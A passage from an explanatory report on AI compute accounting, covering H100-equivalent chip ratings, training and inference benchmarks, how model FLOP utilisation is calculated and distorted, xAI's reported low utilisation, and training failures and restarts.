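| Total | 230,000 | | 275,800 |

The GB200s are 13% of the chips but provide 27% of the arithmetic speed. The H200s count the same as the H100s, although each H200 has 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth than an H100.

The ratios are the same at 16 bits, because every chip in the first table doubles its speed from 16 bits to 8. Not all older chips do. Google lists its previous TPU, the v6e, at 918 teraFLOP/s in both formats, so it equals 0.93 of an H100 at 16 bits but only 0.46 at 8, unless it has a faster 8-bit integer mode, which would also count under Epoch AI's formula. The newer chips have a larger advantage at 4 bits. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so its best speed is still its 8-bit speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, while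 a GB200 is equivalent to 5.1 H100s and a GB300 to 7.6. A million GB300s are 2.5 million H100e by the formula, but 7.6 million if every chip runs in its fastest format.

### Close for training, far off for inference

The formula works fairly well for training. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, times how long a set of chips takes to train a standard model. Nvidia reports that 512 GB300s trained Llama 3.1 405B up to 4.2 times as fast as chips of the H100's generation, and 1.9 times as fast as GB200s had in the previous round. Dividing 4.2 by 1.9 makes a GB200 worth about 2.2 of the older chips, compared with the formula's 2.5.

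The same results show a weakness in the H100e formula, which gives a GB300 and a GB200 the same value. Better software may explain some of the 1.9-fold difference in speed, because the two chips ran in different rounds. When both took part in the June 2026 round, the GB300 was still up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. The GB300 has more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, but the formula includes neither.

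The formula is least reliable for inference. SemiAnalysis runs public tests of how many tokens per second each chip can produce. An operator can serve many users slowly or a few quickly, so a fair comparison has to fix the speed per user. As of October 2026, SemiAnalysis's comparison ran DeepSeek R1 on both chips at 8 bits, with roughly 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request.

| Tokens per second for each user | GB200, tokens per second per chip | H100, tokens per second per chip | Ratio |
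|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 6,310 | 554 | 11 |
| 77 | 5,707 | 224 | 26 |
| 100 | 4,728 | 149 | 32 |

SemiAnalysis doesn't give the dates of these runs or the H100s' serving setup, so poor tuning of the older chip could explain part of the gap, though probably not most of it. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues compared the GB300 with H100s that used the same advanced serving techniques, which they considered a strong baseline. With both chips at 8 bits, the GB300 was up to 65 times as fast. Nvidia lent the newest systems for those tests, but its engineers helped to tune both generations.

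The GB200 does arithmetic 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. No per-chip specification improves by close to a factor of 11, let alone 32. The rest of the gap comes from how large models use memory and the links between chips.

To produce one token, a chip has to read weights from memory and do two operations with each of them. An H100 can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. To keep its arithmetic circuits fully busy, it therefore has to use each weight it reads for about 295 tokens, which means producing tokens for many users at once. R1 needs even larger batches because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 256 blocks of weights called experts, and each token uses only eight of them (plus one that all tokens share). An expert processes one token in 32 on average, so keeping the circuits busy would take a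 batch of about 9,500 tokens. With smaller batches, the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory.

Spreading the experts over many chips allows larger batches. Each chip holds 32 experts per layer when eight chips share the model, but only four when 64 chips share it. This leaves more memory on each chip for users' conversations, and each weight a chip reads is used for eight times as many tokens. But in every layer, the tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts and back, which adds up to about 120 exchanges for each pass through R1.

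GB200s can do all of this inside one group of 72 chips, over links that carry 900 GB/s. H100s can't, because R1 doesn't fit in one server. Its 671 billion weights take up 671 GB at 8 bits each, and the eight chips in an H100 server have 640 GB of memory between them. The exchanges therefore have to use the network between servers, which carries 50 GB/s per chip. A GB200 group has 13,392 GB, enough for nearly 20 copies of the model.

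Comparing the GB200 with the B200 nearly isolates the effect of the links. The two chips have the same memory bandwidth and almost the same memory, and the GB200 is only 1.1 times as fast on paper, but the B200 comes in groups of eight. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports tests from 22 May 2026 in which both chips ran R1 at 4 bits with the same serving software. The GB200's advantage was a factor of 1.15 at 25 tokens per second per user, rose to 4.4 at 125, and then shrank again. At 250 and above, the B200 was slightly ahead because the batches were small enough for eight chips to handle. The effect of the links therefore ranged from almost nothing to a factor of about four, depending on how fast the operator wanted answers.

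More memory can also let a chip run a model faster. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, the GB300 ran DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight V4-Pro up to 2.83 times as fast as the GB200. SemiAnalysis attributes this to the GB300's 50% larger memory, which allows an arrangement of the model that doesn't fit on GB200s. The GB300's higher speed with 4-bit numbers, which the test used, may also have helped.

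The formula overrates the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market because of export rules. The H800 matches the H100's arithmetic speed, so it counts as one H100e. But Nvidia cut the speed of its links from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions, so it should fall furthest behind the H100 on jobs that split a model across many chips. The formula may underrate Huawei's Ascend 950DT. In September 2025, Huawei announced that the chip would have about 1,000 teraFLOP/s at 8 bits, or half an H100e, but 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 has. On work limited by memory bandwidth, such a chip would perform better than half an H100 if its software is good enough.

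Software can make a large difference even between chips with similar ratings. AMD's MI355X is rated at slightly more H100-equivalents (H100e) than Nvidia's GB200, and Patel and colleagues found it competitive with Nvidia's B200 at 8-bit precision. But it fell far behind when they combined 4-bit precision with the multi-server techniques that leading labs use, which they blamed on AMD's software. They also saw AMD nearly double the throughput of DeepSeek's R1 on the same chips in less than two months.

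Comparisons between chips depend on when each chip was tested. Nvidia's Blackwell generation includes the B200, GB200 and GB300, and the next generation, Rubin, has twice Blackwell's peak speed at 8 bits. The cloud company CoreWeave published early tests in which Rubin produced 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200, but the GB200 results dated from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's Rubin figures, which they had not verified, with their own GB300 results from July 2026. In that comparison, Rubin's lead was about twofold at up to 100 tokens per second for each user, and about fourfold at 200.

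### Does a mixed fleet train badly?

Chips that train one model together have to synchronize their work. In a common arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. The groups then exchange and average the changes they have calculated for the weights, and none can start the next step until the average is ready. Each step therefore takes as long as the slowest group needs, plus the time for the exchange.

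Even identical chips lose time waiting for one another. Suppose each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of stalling during a step. Stalls would delay about 1% of steps with 1,000 chips and about 86% with 200,000. If some of the chips are an older, slower type, the others have to wait at every step unless engineers give the faster ones more of the work.

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* uses this argument to explain why SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. It credits the view to Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, which also cites a very low reported utilisation rate at xAI. The mix probably caused some trouble. According to Ibarra and colleagues, the low-level programs that engineers write for the H100's generation don't run on Blackwell chips, so a mixed cluster needs two sets of them.

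But a mix of chip types can't by itself explain very low utilisation. If the faster chips had waited for the slower ones, so that all 230,000 worked at the pace of an H100, Colossus 1 would still have delivered 230,000 of its 276,000 H100e, a loss of 17%. SpaceX could also have left the GB200s out and trained on the other 200,000 chips, which all have the same arithmetic speed.

*SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) has better evidence, though it comes from unnamed people and SpaceX didn't respond to a request for comment. These people told Bloomberg that the company had planned to train its most advanced models on three data centre campuses at once. The connections between Colossus 1 and the other two campuses, more than 10 miles away, caused delays, and ageing network equipment made the delays worse. The mix of chip types complicated the work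 further.

The evidence is fairly good that Colossus 1 was a poor fit for a three-campus training run, but weak that it was unsuitable for training on its own. xAI reported in February 2025 that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs there, before the GB200s arrived. That September, after they were installed, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) still described the site as the largest working "single-coherent cluster" outside Google. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* claimed that the company couldn't make the data centre work for Grok. Musk, quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, explained the rental by saying that training had already moved to Colossus 2.

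An H100e total for the three campuses would have correctly summed their peak speeds but overstated the largest training run SpaceX could carry out. The split matters much less for inference, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests, so a GB200 in Memphis doesn't have to wait for an H100. Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 mainly to raise the usage limits on Claude.

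## How is model FLOP utilisation calculated, and what can distort it?

Totals in H100 equivalents add up peak speeds, and no training run reaches the peak. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) shows how close a run comes:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Google researchers introduced model FLOP utilisation (MFU) in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. Engineers can count the chips and measure how fast tokens are processed. But FLOP per token and peak FLOP/s depend on conventions, and these conventions cause most of the problems with reported MFU.

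### Six FLOP per weight per token

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes 2 FLOP because the chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, explains that the chip has to calculate both the effect of the weights and the effect of the inputs, which it then uses in the calculation for the previous layer. Training a model with N weights therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token.

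The rule leaves out most of the cost of attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same text. The cost of these comparisons depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. For a model of standard proportions, the formulas in Kaplan and colleagues imply that attention increases the 6N by a fraction of

text length in tokens ÷ (12 × model width)

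where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Meta's Llama 3 405B has a width of 16,384, and Meta trained it mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so attention adds 1/24, or about 4%. Near the end of pre-training, Meta lengthened the sequences to as many as 131,072 tokens, and at that length the same formula gives 67%.

Attention also makes up a larger share of the work in small models, which are narrower. *ForgeTrain* (2026) counted each type of operation separately and found that attention made up 26.5% of the work for a model with 130 million weights and 15.2% for one with a billion. The rule's other omissions, such as the conversion of tokens into numbers and back, make little difference in a very large model.

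### A worked example with Llama 3 405B

Llama 3 405B, released in July 2024, is still a useful example because Meta published all the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the main configuration used 16,384 H100s at an MFU of 41%. The other inputs are the model's 405 billion weights, its 15.6 trillion training tokens and the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
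|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 6 × 405 billion | 2.43 × 10^12 |
| Peak speed of all chips | 16,384 × 989 × 10^12 | 1.62 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Speed achieved | 41% of the peak | 6.64 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Tokens per second | speed achieved ÷ FLOP per token | 2.73 million |
| Training time | 15.6 trillion ÷ 2.73 million | 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days |

The 66-day result is plausible, since Meta describes one 54-day period as a snapshot of pre-training. The real run probably took somewhat longer, because Meta used "up to" about 16,000 chips, MFU fell to 38% on the longest sequences, and failures and maintenance interrupted the run 466 times in those 54 days. Meta reports spending more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. At exactly 90%, 66 days of training would take 73 calendar days.

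The estimated training time also depends on how Meta counted FLOP. The PaLM formula, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reproduces, adds a term for attention to the 6N, raising the FLOP per token by 8% for Llama 3 405B. If Meta's 41% included that term, the chips processed 2.52 million tokens per second, and the estimate rises from 66 days to 72 before any interruptions.

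### Chips that are on, busy or repeating work

People use "utilisation" for several other quantities, most of which are higher than MFU. One is the share of a company's chips that are switched on. This measures how much of the fleet is available, but a chip can be on all day without training anything.

The "GPU utilisation" shown in monitoring software can be much higher than MFU, because it is usually the share of time in which the chip is running any program at all. Suppose a training step takes 10 milliseconds. For 2 milliseconds the chip multiplies matrices at its peak speed, and for the other 8 it runs programs that move data through memory or exchange results with other chips. The software shows 100% because some program is running throughout, but the MFU is 20%.

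Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured MFU and GPU utilisation in almost 3,000 short training runs on six types of GPU. They varied the batch size, the number of examples the chip processes together, from 1 to 128. Average MFU rose from around 1% at the smallest batch size to between 28% and 44% at the largest, depending on the GPU. On AMD's MI210, GPU utilisation was 100% at every batch size, so it did not reflect the increase in useful work.

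Even a chip that did nothing but multiply matrices would fall short of 100% MFU. The H100's rated peak assumes that its matrix circuits run at 1,830 megahertz. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) reports that an H100 averaged 1,352 megahertz during a long series of large 16-bit multiplications, because the chip slows down to stay within its power and temperature limits. At that clock speed, it could reach at most 74% of its rated peak. This was one chip doing one kind of job, but it suggests that Meta's 41% was closer to the achievable maximum than a comparison with 100% implies.

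Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is closer to MFU but also counts repeated work. During training, chips normally store intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them. If memory is short, engineers can have the chips discard these results and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per weight per token, which makes HFU a third higher than MFU.

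*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) reports step times for a model with 530 billion weights on 280 GPUs. Each step took 49.05 seconds with full repetition, and 37.83 seconds with a method that repeated only the calculations that needed the least compute and spread the stored results over more chips. The faster version had an MFU of 56.0% and an HFU of 57.0%. The step times imply that the slower version had an MFU of about 43% but an HFU of about 58%. Judged by HFU, the two versions look equally good, although the slower one took 30% longer to do the same training.

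MFU can also leave out the time that a run loses to failures. Reflection AI, an American developer, pre-trained its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). MFU was 21% when the run was going smoothly, and averaged 18% with the slow period after each restart included. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went on training steps that the company kept, a share it calls goodput. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of the chips' peak over the whole period.

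Beam's published totals give a similar answer. Beam has 23.4 billion active weights and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the 6N rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, the chips could have done 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 21.9 days, so they achieved about 13% of that. Applying the 21% to the full 21.9 days would overestimate Beam's training compute by more than half.

### One run can have several MFUs

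The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs at 272.8 billion tokens a day. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives two MFUs for this speed, 43.7% and 38.9%. The higher figure counts attention as if the model compared every token with every other token in the text. The lower one counts only comparisons with earlier tokens, which are about half of the total and the only ones a language model uses. The difference between the two figures comes from half of the full attention computation, so subtracting it from the lower figure gives the MFU with no attention counted, as under the 6N rule.

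Both of DeepSeek's figures use the chips' 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did much of the training in an 8-bit format, for which the peak is twice as high. With three ways to count attention and two possible peaks, the same run has six MFUs:

| Attention counted | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | MFU, 16-bit peak | MFU, 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 338 | 34% | 17% |
| Earlier tokens only | 385 | 39% | 19% |
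| All tokens | 432 | 44% | 22% |

Neither the 16-bit peak nor the 8-bit peak is quite right for a run that uses both formats, so Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak from how long each part of the work would take at full speed. If an H100 did half of its FLOP at 16 bits and half at 8, its effective peak would be about 1,319 teraFLOP/s. This is lower than the simple average of the two peaks, 1,484, because the 16-bit half takes twice as long as the 8-bit half.

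MFU can fall when training gets faster, because the peak speed it is measured against depends on the number format. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that 128 H100s training a model the size of GPT-3 reached an MFU of 54% at 16 bits and 39.5% at 8 bits, each relative to its own peak, even though the 8-bit version ran 46% more FLOP/s. MFU can also rise when training doesn't get faster. In a run on 6,144 GB200s that Pedersen and colleagues followed, engineers switched from a mix of formats to 16 bits only. The speed stayed roughly the same, but MFU went up because the peak in the denominator was lower.

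The safest way to estimate training compute from a reported MFU is to multiply it by the peak the developer used to calculate it. Multiplying DeepSeek's 39% by the 8-bit peak instead would double the compute attributed to V3.

The MFU calculation for a sparse model, such as a mixture of experts, should count only the active weights. Beam has 501.3 billion weights in total, 21 times its active number, so using the total would turn an MFU of 21% into an impossible 450%. But even a correct MFU doesn't show how much arithmetic a sparse model saves. DeepSeek's V3, which is sparse, and Llama 3 405B, which uses all its weights for every token, had similar MFUs on chips with the same peak speed. Yet V3 processed about 1,540 tokens per second on each GPU, nine times as many as Llama's roughly 167.

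Developers also have to decide which parts of a system count as the model. *Innata-0* (2026) describes a video generator that trains with the help of a second network, whose weights stay fixed. MFU was 25.3% excluding the second network's computation and 31.0% including it. Both figures are defensible, since training required that computation, but they aren't comparable.

### Checking reported MFU against the hardware

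Formulas for FLOP per token can also simply be wrong. In May 2026, Pedersen and colleagues published a way to check them with two counters built into Nvidia's chips. One records the share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits are working, and the other records the clock speed:

utilisation from counters = share of cycles with matrix circuits active × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

This calculation requires no knowledge of the model. The researchers first tested the method on single matrix multiplications, whose exact amount of arithmetic they knew. They ran 500 of random sizes for each combination of chip and number format. The average error was between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points. The counters usually read too high because chips process matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill any empty space with zeros, and the counters include the operations on those zeros.

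The study then compared the counters with the MFU that training software had reported for 608 jobs on H100s at Nvidia, which used between 8 and 5,888 chips each. The averages were almost identical, at 25.1% for reported MFU and 25.0% for the counters. But for individual jobs, the two differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and their correlation was only 0.53. The study's headline correlation of 0.78 leaves out 82 jobs affected by two errors in the software's FLOP formulas. Outsiders can't correct for such errors when they read a reported MFU, so 0.53 is the better guide to how reliable the figure is.

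The worst example was a job on 288 chips, training a sparse model with 16 billion weights. The software reported an MFU of 54%, which made the job look like one of the most efficient in the fleet, but the counters showed 26%. The model shrank each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, while the formula used 2,048 throughout. Correcting the formula reduced the MFU to 18%, about a third of the reported figure. Padding with zeros may explain part of the gap between the corrected figure and the counters' 26%, since it wastes the most work on small matrices.

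The second error was that the software treated every layer as the same type, even in models that mix several types. One job with such a model had a reported MFU of 24.5%, while its counters showed 15.6%. After engineers fixed the formula, the reported MFU for later runs of a similar model was within one percentage point of the counters' figure.

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large disagreements came from bad formulas rather than bad counters. They have good evidence for the two errors they traced, but even without those 82 jobs, about one job in six still differed by more than 10 points, and they don't explain why. All 608 jobs also came from one research group using one software package over two weeks, so other developers' formulas could be better or worse. Agreement was closer for the biggest jobs, with an average difference below 5 points in every group with 768 chips or more.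 That is encouraging, because large runs matter most when comparing labs.

The counters also measure something slightly different from MFU. For a video model on 256 GB200s, the software reported 26% and the counters showed 34%. The chips were repeating the forward pass to save memory, and adding this work to the formula raised the reported figure to 33%. The researchers treat this as a correction, but by the PaLM paper's definition, 26% was the correct MFU and 33% was the HFU.

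Counters are still useful to whoever runs the chips. At the time of Nvidia's review, only about 20% of the workloads in the clusters it examined reported MFU, and the counters cover the rest. On one job with 256 H100s, engineers used the counters to find a debugging option left on by mistake, and switching it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold. Outsiders can't read another company's counters, so they have to rely on the MFUs that developers choose to publish.

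## How much does utilisation differ between labs and data centres?

Published MFUs for large language models range from about 8% to 54%. The highest figures come from short benchmarks and carefully tuned pre-training runs. Averages over whole clusters are much lower, even at Nvidia, so it is hard to judge a lab by its MFU without knowing which jobs, chips and hours it covers.

### Measured figures

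Pedersen and colleagues found that training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks on several of Nvidia's own large clusters. They consider 35–50% healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads had a reported MFU, so the true average could have been quite different. In December, Nvidia (2026) published a wider measurement based on counters built into its chips. It covered 54.8 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 6,300 chips running for a year. General training of language models averaged 17.2%, and the best-tuned runs reached 30–40%.

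The table compares these averages with figures for particular models, and all the numbers are relative to the chips' 16-bit peak. Patel and Nishball published the three benchmark results, which came from Nvidia's Eos cluster.

| Where | Work | Chips | Date | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Eos cluster | Benchmark, GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | 128 H100s | January 2024 | 34% |
| Nvidia's Eos cluster | Same benchmark | 128 H100s | December 2024 | 54% |
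| Nvidia's Eos cluster | Benchmark, Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 H100s | Published August 2025 | about 54% |
| Meta | Pre-training, Llama 3 405B | 16,384 H100s | 2024 | 41% |
| DeepSeek | Pre-training, V3 | 2,048 H800s | 2024 | 39% |
| Reflection AI | Pre-training, Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 2026 | 21% steady, 18% with slow restarts |
| Reflection AI | Beam, texts of 32,000 tokens | GB300s | 2026 | 13.7% |
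| Reflection AI | Beam, texts of 512,000 tokens | GB300s | 2026 | 7.7% |
| Nvidia's internal clusters | Training jobs that reported MFU | Several clusters | Published May 2026 | about 20% |
| Nvidia's counter data | General language-model training | 54.8 million GPU-hours | Published December 2026 | 17.2% |

Both the 54% and the 17.2% come from Nvidia's hardware, so the gap between a tuned benchmark and everyday work inside one company is about as large as the gap between any two labs in the table.

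Software alone can change MFU a great deal. The two GPT-3 benchmarks used the same number of H100s to train the same model, and the second got nearly 60% more training out of them. Patel and Nishball credit Nvidia's engineers, who had written faster programs for multiplying matrices and found ways to exchange data using less of each chip. With 8-bit numbers, MFU rose less, from 29.5% to 39.5%. A lab that fell a year behind on software in 2024 could have lost as much training as if it had a third fewer chips.

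Meta's older software may also explain some of the gap between its 41% and the 54% that the later benchmark reached with the same model. Meta also used far more chips, which usually makes high utilisation harder to achieve. The benchmark's MFU barely changed between 576 and 2,304 chips.

The choice of data centre seems to matter less, at least among professionally run ones. Patel and Nishball found that an older H100 service from Google Cloud achieved about 10% lower MFU than average on a model with 70 billion weights, and 15–20% lower on a sparse model. These differences are relative, so a run that would get 40% on an average service might get 36% there, or 32–34% if the model is sparse.

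Reflection got more arithmetic from each chip than Meta did, at about half the MFU, because its GB300s are much faster than Meta's H100s. Beam's MFU was 21%, which Reflection measured against a peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Each GB300 therefore achieved about 470 teraFLOP/s, while Meta's H100s achieved about 405 at 41% MFU. Comparing two labs by MFU also requires knowing which chips they use.

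The two lowest figures in the table come from a later stage of Beam's training, when Reflection taught the model to handle longer texts. They probably exaggerate the fall in efficiency, because Reflection's FLOP count left out attention. Attention added only about 2% in pre-training but much more on long texts, so the chips may have been doing a lot of arithmetic that the 7.7% doesn't include.

### The xAI memo

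In April 2026, Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had just become president of xAI, told staff in a memo that the training performance of the company's compute was "embarrassingly low" and that xAI planned to improve it significantly within two months. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* quoted the memo but gave no MFU.

Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival firm told her that 11% was appallingly low, but also said that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get past 40%. The 11% figure rests on one unnamed source, but Nicolls's own words make it easy to believe that utilisation was poor.

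Press reports disagree about how many chips xAI had. The Information put it at around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gave 550,000 and described them as H100s and H200s. Both figures are chip counts, but Mujtaba's description can't be right, because Colossus 1 had only 200,000 chips of those types and SpaceX filled Colossus 2 with newer Blackwell chips. The 550,000 is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the two sites' computing power at the end of 2025, which was about 554,000 H100 equivalents from only 340,000 chips, so somebody may have mistaken H100 equivalents for a chip count.

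A count of 500,000 chips in April is plausible. If all the additions were Blackwells, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 million H100e for mid-2026 implies about 670,000 chips by then, and April falls between the two dates. On the same assumption, a fleet of 500,000 would have included about 300,000 Blackwells and equalled about 960,000 H100e.

Mujtaba took 11% of 550,000 and concluded that xAI was using the equivalent of about 60,000 GPUs. That makes it sound as if 60,000 chips were working while 490,000 stood idle. But MFU compares the speed of useful arithmetic with a rated peak, and all 550,000 chips could have been running the whole time at 11%. Rivals don't reach 100% either. To match xAI's output, a rival with the same kinds of chips and an MFU of 40% would need

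550,000 × 11% ÷ 40% ≈ 150,000 chips

or about 140,000 if xAI had 500,000. That would still be a severe loss, but the fleet would be worth two and a half times what the "60,000" suggests.

Even 40% may be too high a benchmark for xAI's 11%. If the 11% was an average over everything xAI was training, including small experiments, Nvidia's 17.2% is a closer match, and a company with Nvidia's average would need about 350,000 chips to equal xAI's 550,000. If it described large pre-training runs, the rival researcher's reaction was fair. The Information seems to have meant the whole fleet, but it didn't say which jobs the average covered or whether idle chips counted. The figure also depends on the number format, since 11% of the 8-bit peak would be 22% of the 16-bit peak.

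Mujtaba also put utilisation at 43% across Meta's fleet and 46% across Google's, without giving a source. Those figures match what Meta published for one configuration of its Llama 3 405B pre-training run and what Google published for PaLM's pre-training run in 2022. Figures from single runs are a poor guide to the average across either company's chips.

xAI planned to raise its MFU to 50%, according to Mujtaba, who gave no date for the target. Among the runs in the table, only the benchmarks exceed that. No newer MFU for the company seems to have come out. Musk was evidently still unhappy in November, when he warned SpaceX engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence, as Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported. By then a wasted chip also had a clear price, because SpaceX could have rented it to another lab.

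### Communication and slow operations

Chips that share a model have to exchange results in every training step. Engineers try to reduce the time spent waiting for these exchanges by making each chip calculate and communicate at the same time, but both activities compete for the same processors inside the chip. While preparing Beam's training software, Reflection found that a routine for rescaling numbers between layers occupied so many of these processors that communication stalled. Replacing the routine cut the time per step by 10%.

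Monitoring a big run can also slow it down. Gathering many statistics on the model's health one by one from about 6,000 chips added about 15 seconds to every step Reflection measured. Packing the statistics together cut this to about one second.

Adding chips doesn't always lower MFU much. In Patel and Nishball's tests of Llama 3 70B, going from 64 H100s to about 2,000 lowered the 16-bit MFU only from 54.5% to 53.7%. The 8-bit MFU fell further, from 38.1% to 35.5%, probably because faster arithmetic leaves less time to hide the communication. But these tests used far fewer GPUs than the largest runs. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short summary of The Information's report, attributes xAI's result partly to slow connections when tens of thousands of GPUs had to synchronise.

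Even a chip that never waits for another chip spends time on operations that hardly count towards MFU. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2021) measured the training of BERT, an early language model, and found that matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the FLOP but only 61% of the running time. The other 39% went to simple operations that do little arithmetic but move a lot of data in and out of memory.

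### Failures and restarts

If one chip fails during pre-training, the whole job usually stops, because every chip needs the others' results to continue. Engineers replace the faulty part, load the last saved copy of the model onto all the chips, and repeat the training steps done since that copy was saved.

Beam's 21.9-day pre-training run needed 103 of these recoveries. Excluding the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes, the run stopped about once every 4.7 hours. Power faults sometimes took down the entire fleet. When network cards broke, a bug in Nvidia's communication software made the job hang silently until a timer killed it. Other stops came from faulty switches between chips, memory errors, slow storage and login credentials that expired during the run.

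The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new training step. The chips then took another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%, so Reflection estimates that a typical restart takes roughly an hour in total. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it had recovered.

Beam's goodput, the share of time spent on steps that Reflection kept, was 77% if the 1.7 days of other work are counted as lost. Excluding those days raises it to about 83%, so stoppages and repeated steps took up about a sixth of the time available for the run. That sixth does not include the loss from the slow return to full speed.

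Some of this was avoidable, because Reflection relaunched the job for the last fifth of the steps with fixes that included better detection of faulty hardware and a different schedule for saving the model. The share of time spent on lasting progress rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, so the same chips did 26% more training per day. New hardware often has these problems early on. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200, whose copper links remained unreliable even after extensive testing. Beam trained on the GB200's successor, which has the same 72-chip design.

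Failures become much more disruptive as runs grow. If each chip in a 100,000-chip run caused stops as often as Beam's did, the job would stop every 17 minutes. Meta's run on 16,384 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and the same rate per chip would stop a 100,000-chip run every 27 minutes. With Beam's recovery times, such a run would almost never reach full speed. A lab training on 100,000 chips therefore needs more reliable hardware, or software that can keep training without the failed part.

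Developers also keep spare chips. Reflection used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for its main job and ran less important work on the other eight, which could be used as replacements when something broke. Beam's pre-training run used 6,144 chips from racks that held 6,912, and a chip count would include all 6,912.

### Experiments and reinforcement learning

Chips used for research are idle more often than chips on a long pre-training run. Palazzolo explains that researchers use many GPUs for a burst of training, then fewer while they study the results and decide what to try next. Denain and Wu also list failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. Idle time lowers a lab's MFU only if the lab includes it in the calculation. If a lab's jobs run at 30% MFU but its chips are idle a third of the time, its MFU is 20% with idle time included and 30% without it.

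A lab that pushes its researchers to keep chips busy may raise utilisation without getting more useful work done. Some xAI teams reportedly reran finished tests to make their usage look higher, according to *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%*. Repeating a finished training test can raise MFU because the chips are still doing real arithmetic, even though the lab learns nothing from it.

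Reinforcement learning (RL) lowers MFU for a different reason. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely. The model generates each attempt one token at a time, so the chips' arithmetic circuits often wait for data from memory, as they do in inference. An attempt may also pause while a program the model wrote runs on another computer, and the chips that update the weights can run out of finished attempts to train on.

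Beam's main RL stage used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts. Between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated attempts for every chip that updated the weights. Reflection doesn't give an MFU for this stage. If, for example, 80% of the chips generated text at 5% of their peak and the other 20% trained at 20%, average utilisation would be 8%.

That is in line with what others assume. Denain and Wu use 15–35% for pre-training, and for RL 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Neither RL range comes from direct measurement, but both are lower than the range for pre-training. A lab that moves chips from pre-training to RL will therefore lower its average MFU, even if the change makes its models better. An MFU of 11% would be unremarkable for a lab that was mostly doing RL, but the reports on xAI don't give its split between pre-training and RL.

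RL does cope better with failures. Reflection recorded 99 failures during the four weeks, or about one every seven hours, but only 16% affected the chips updating the weights. The others hit chips generating attempts, and engineers could replace those chips while the rest of the job continued. Automatic systems resolved 90% of all the failures.

### Two fleets from chip count to training run

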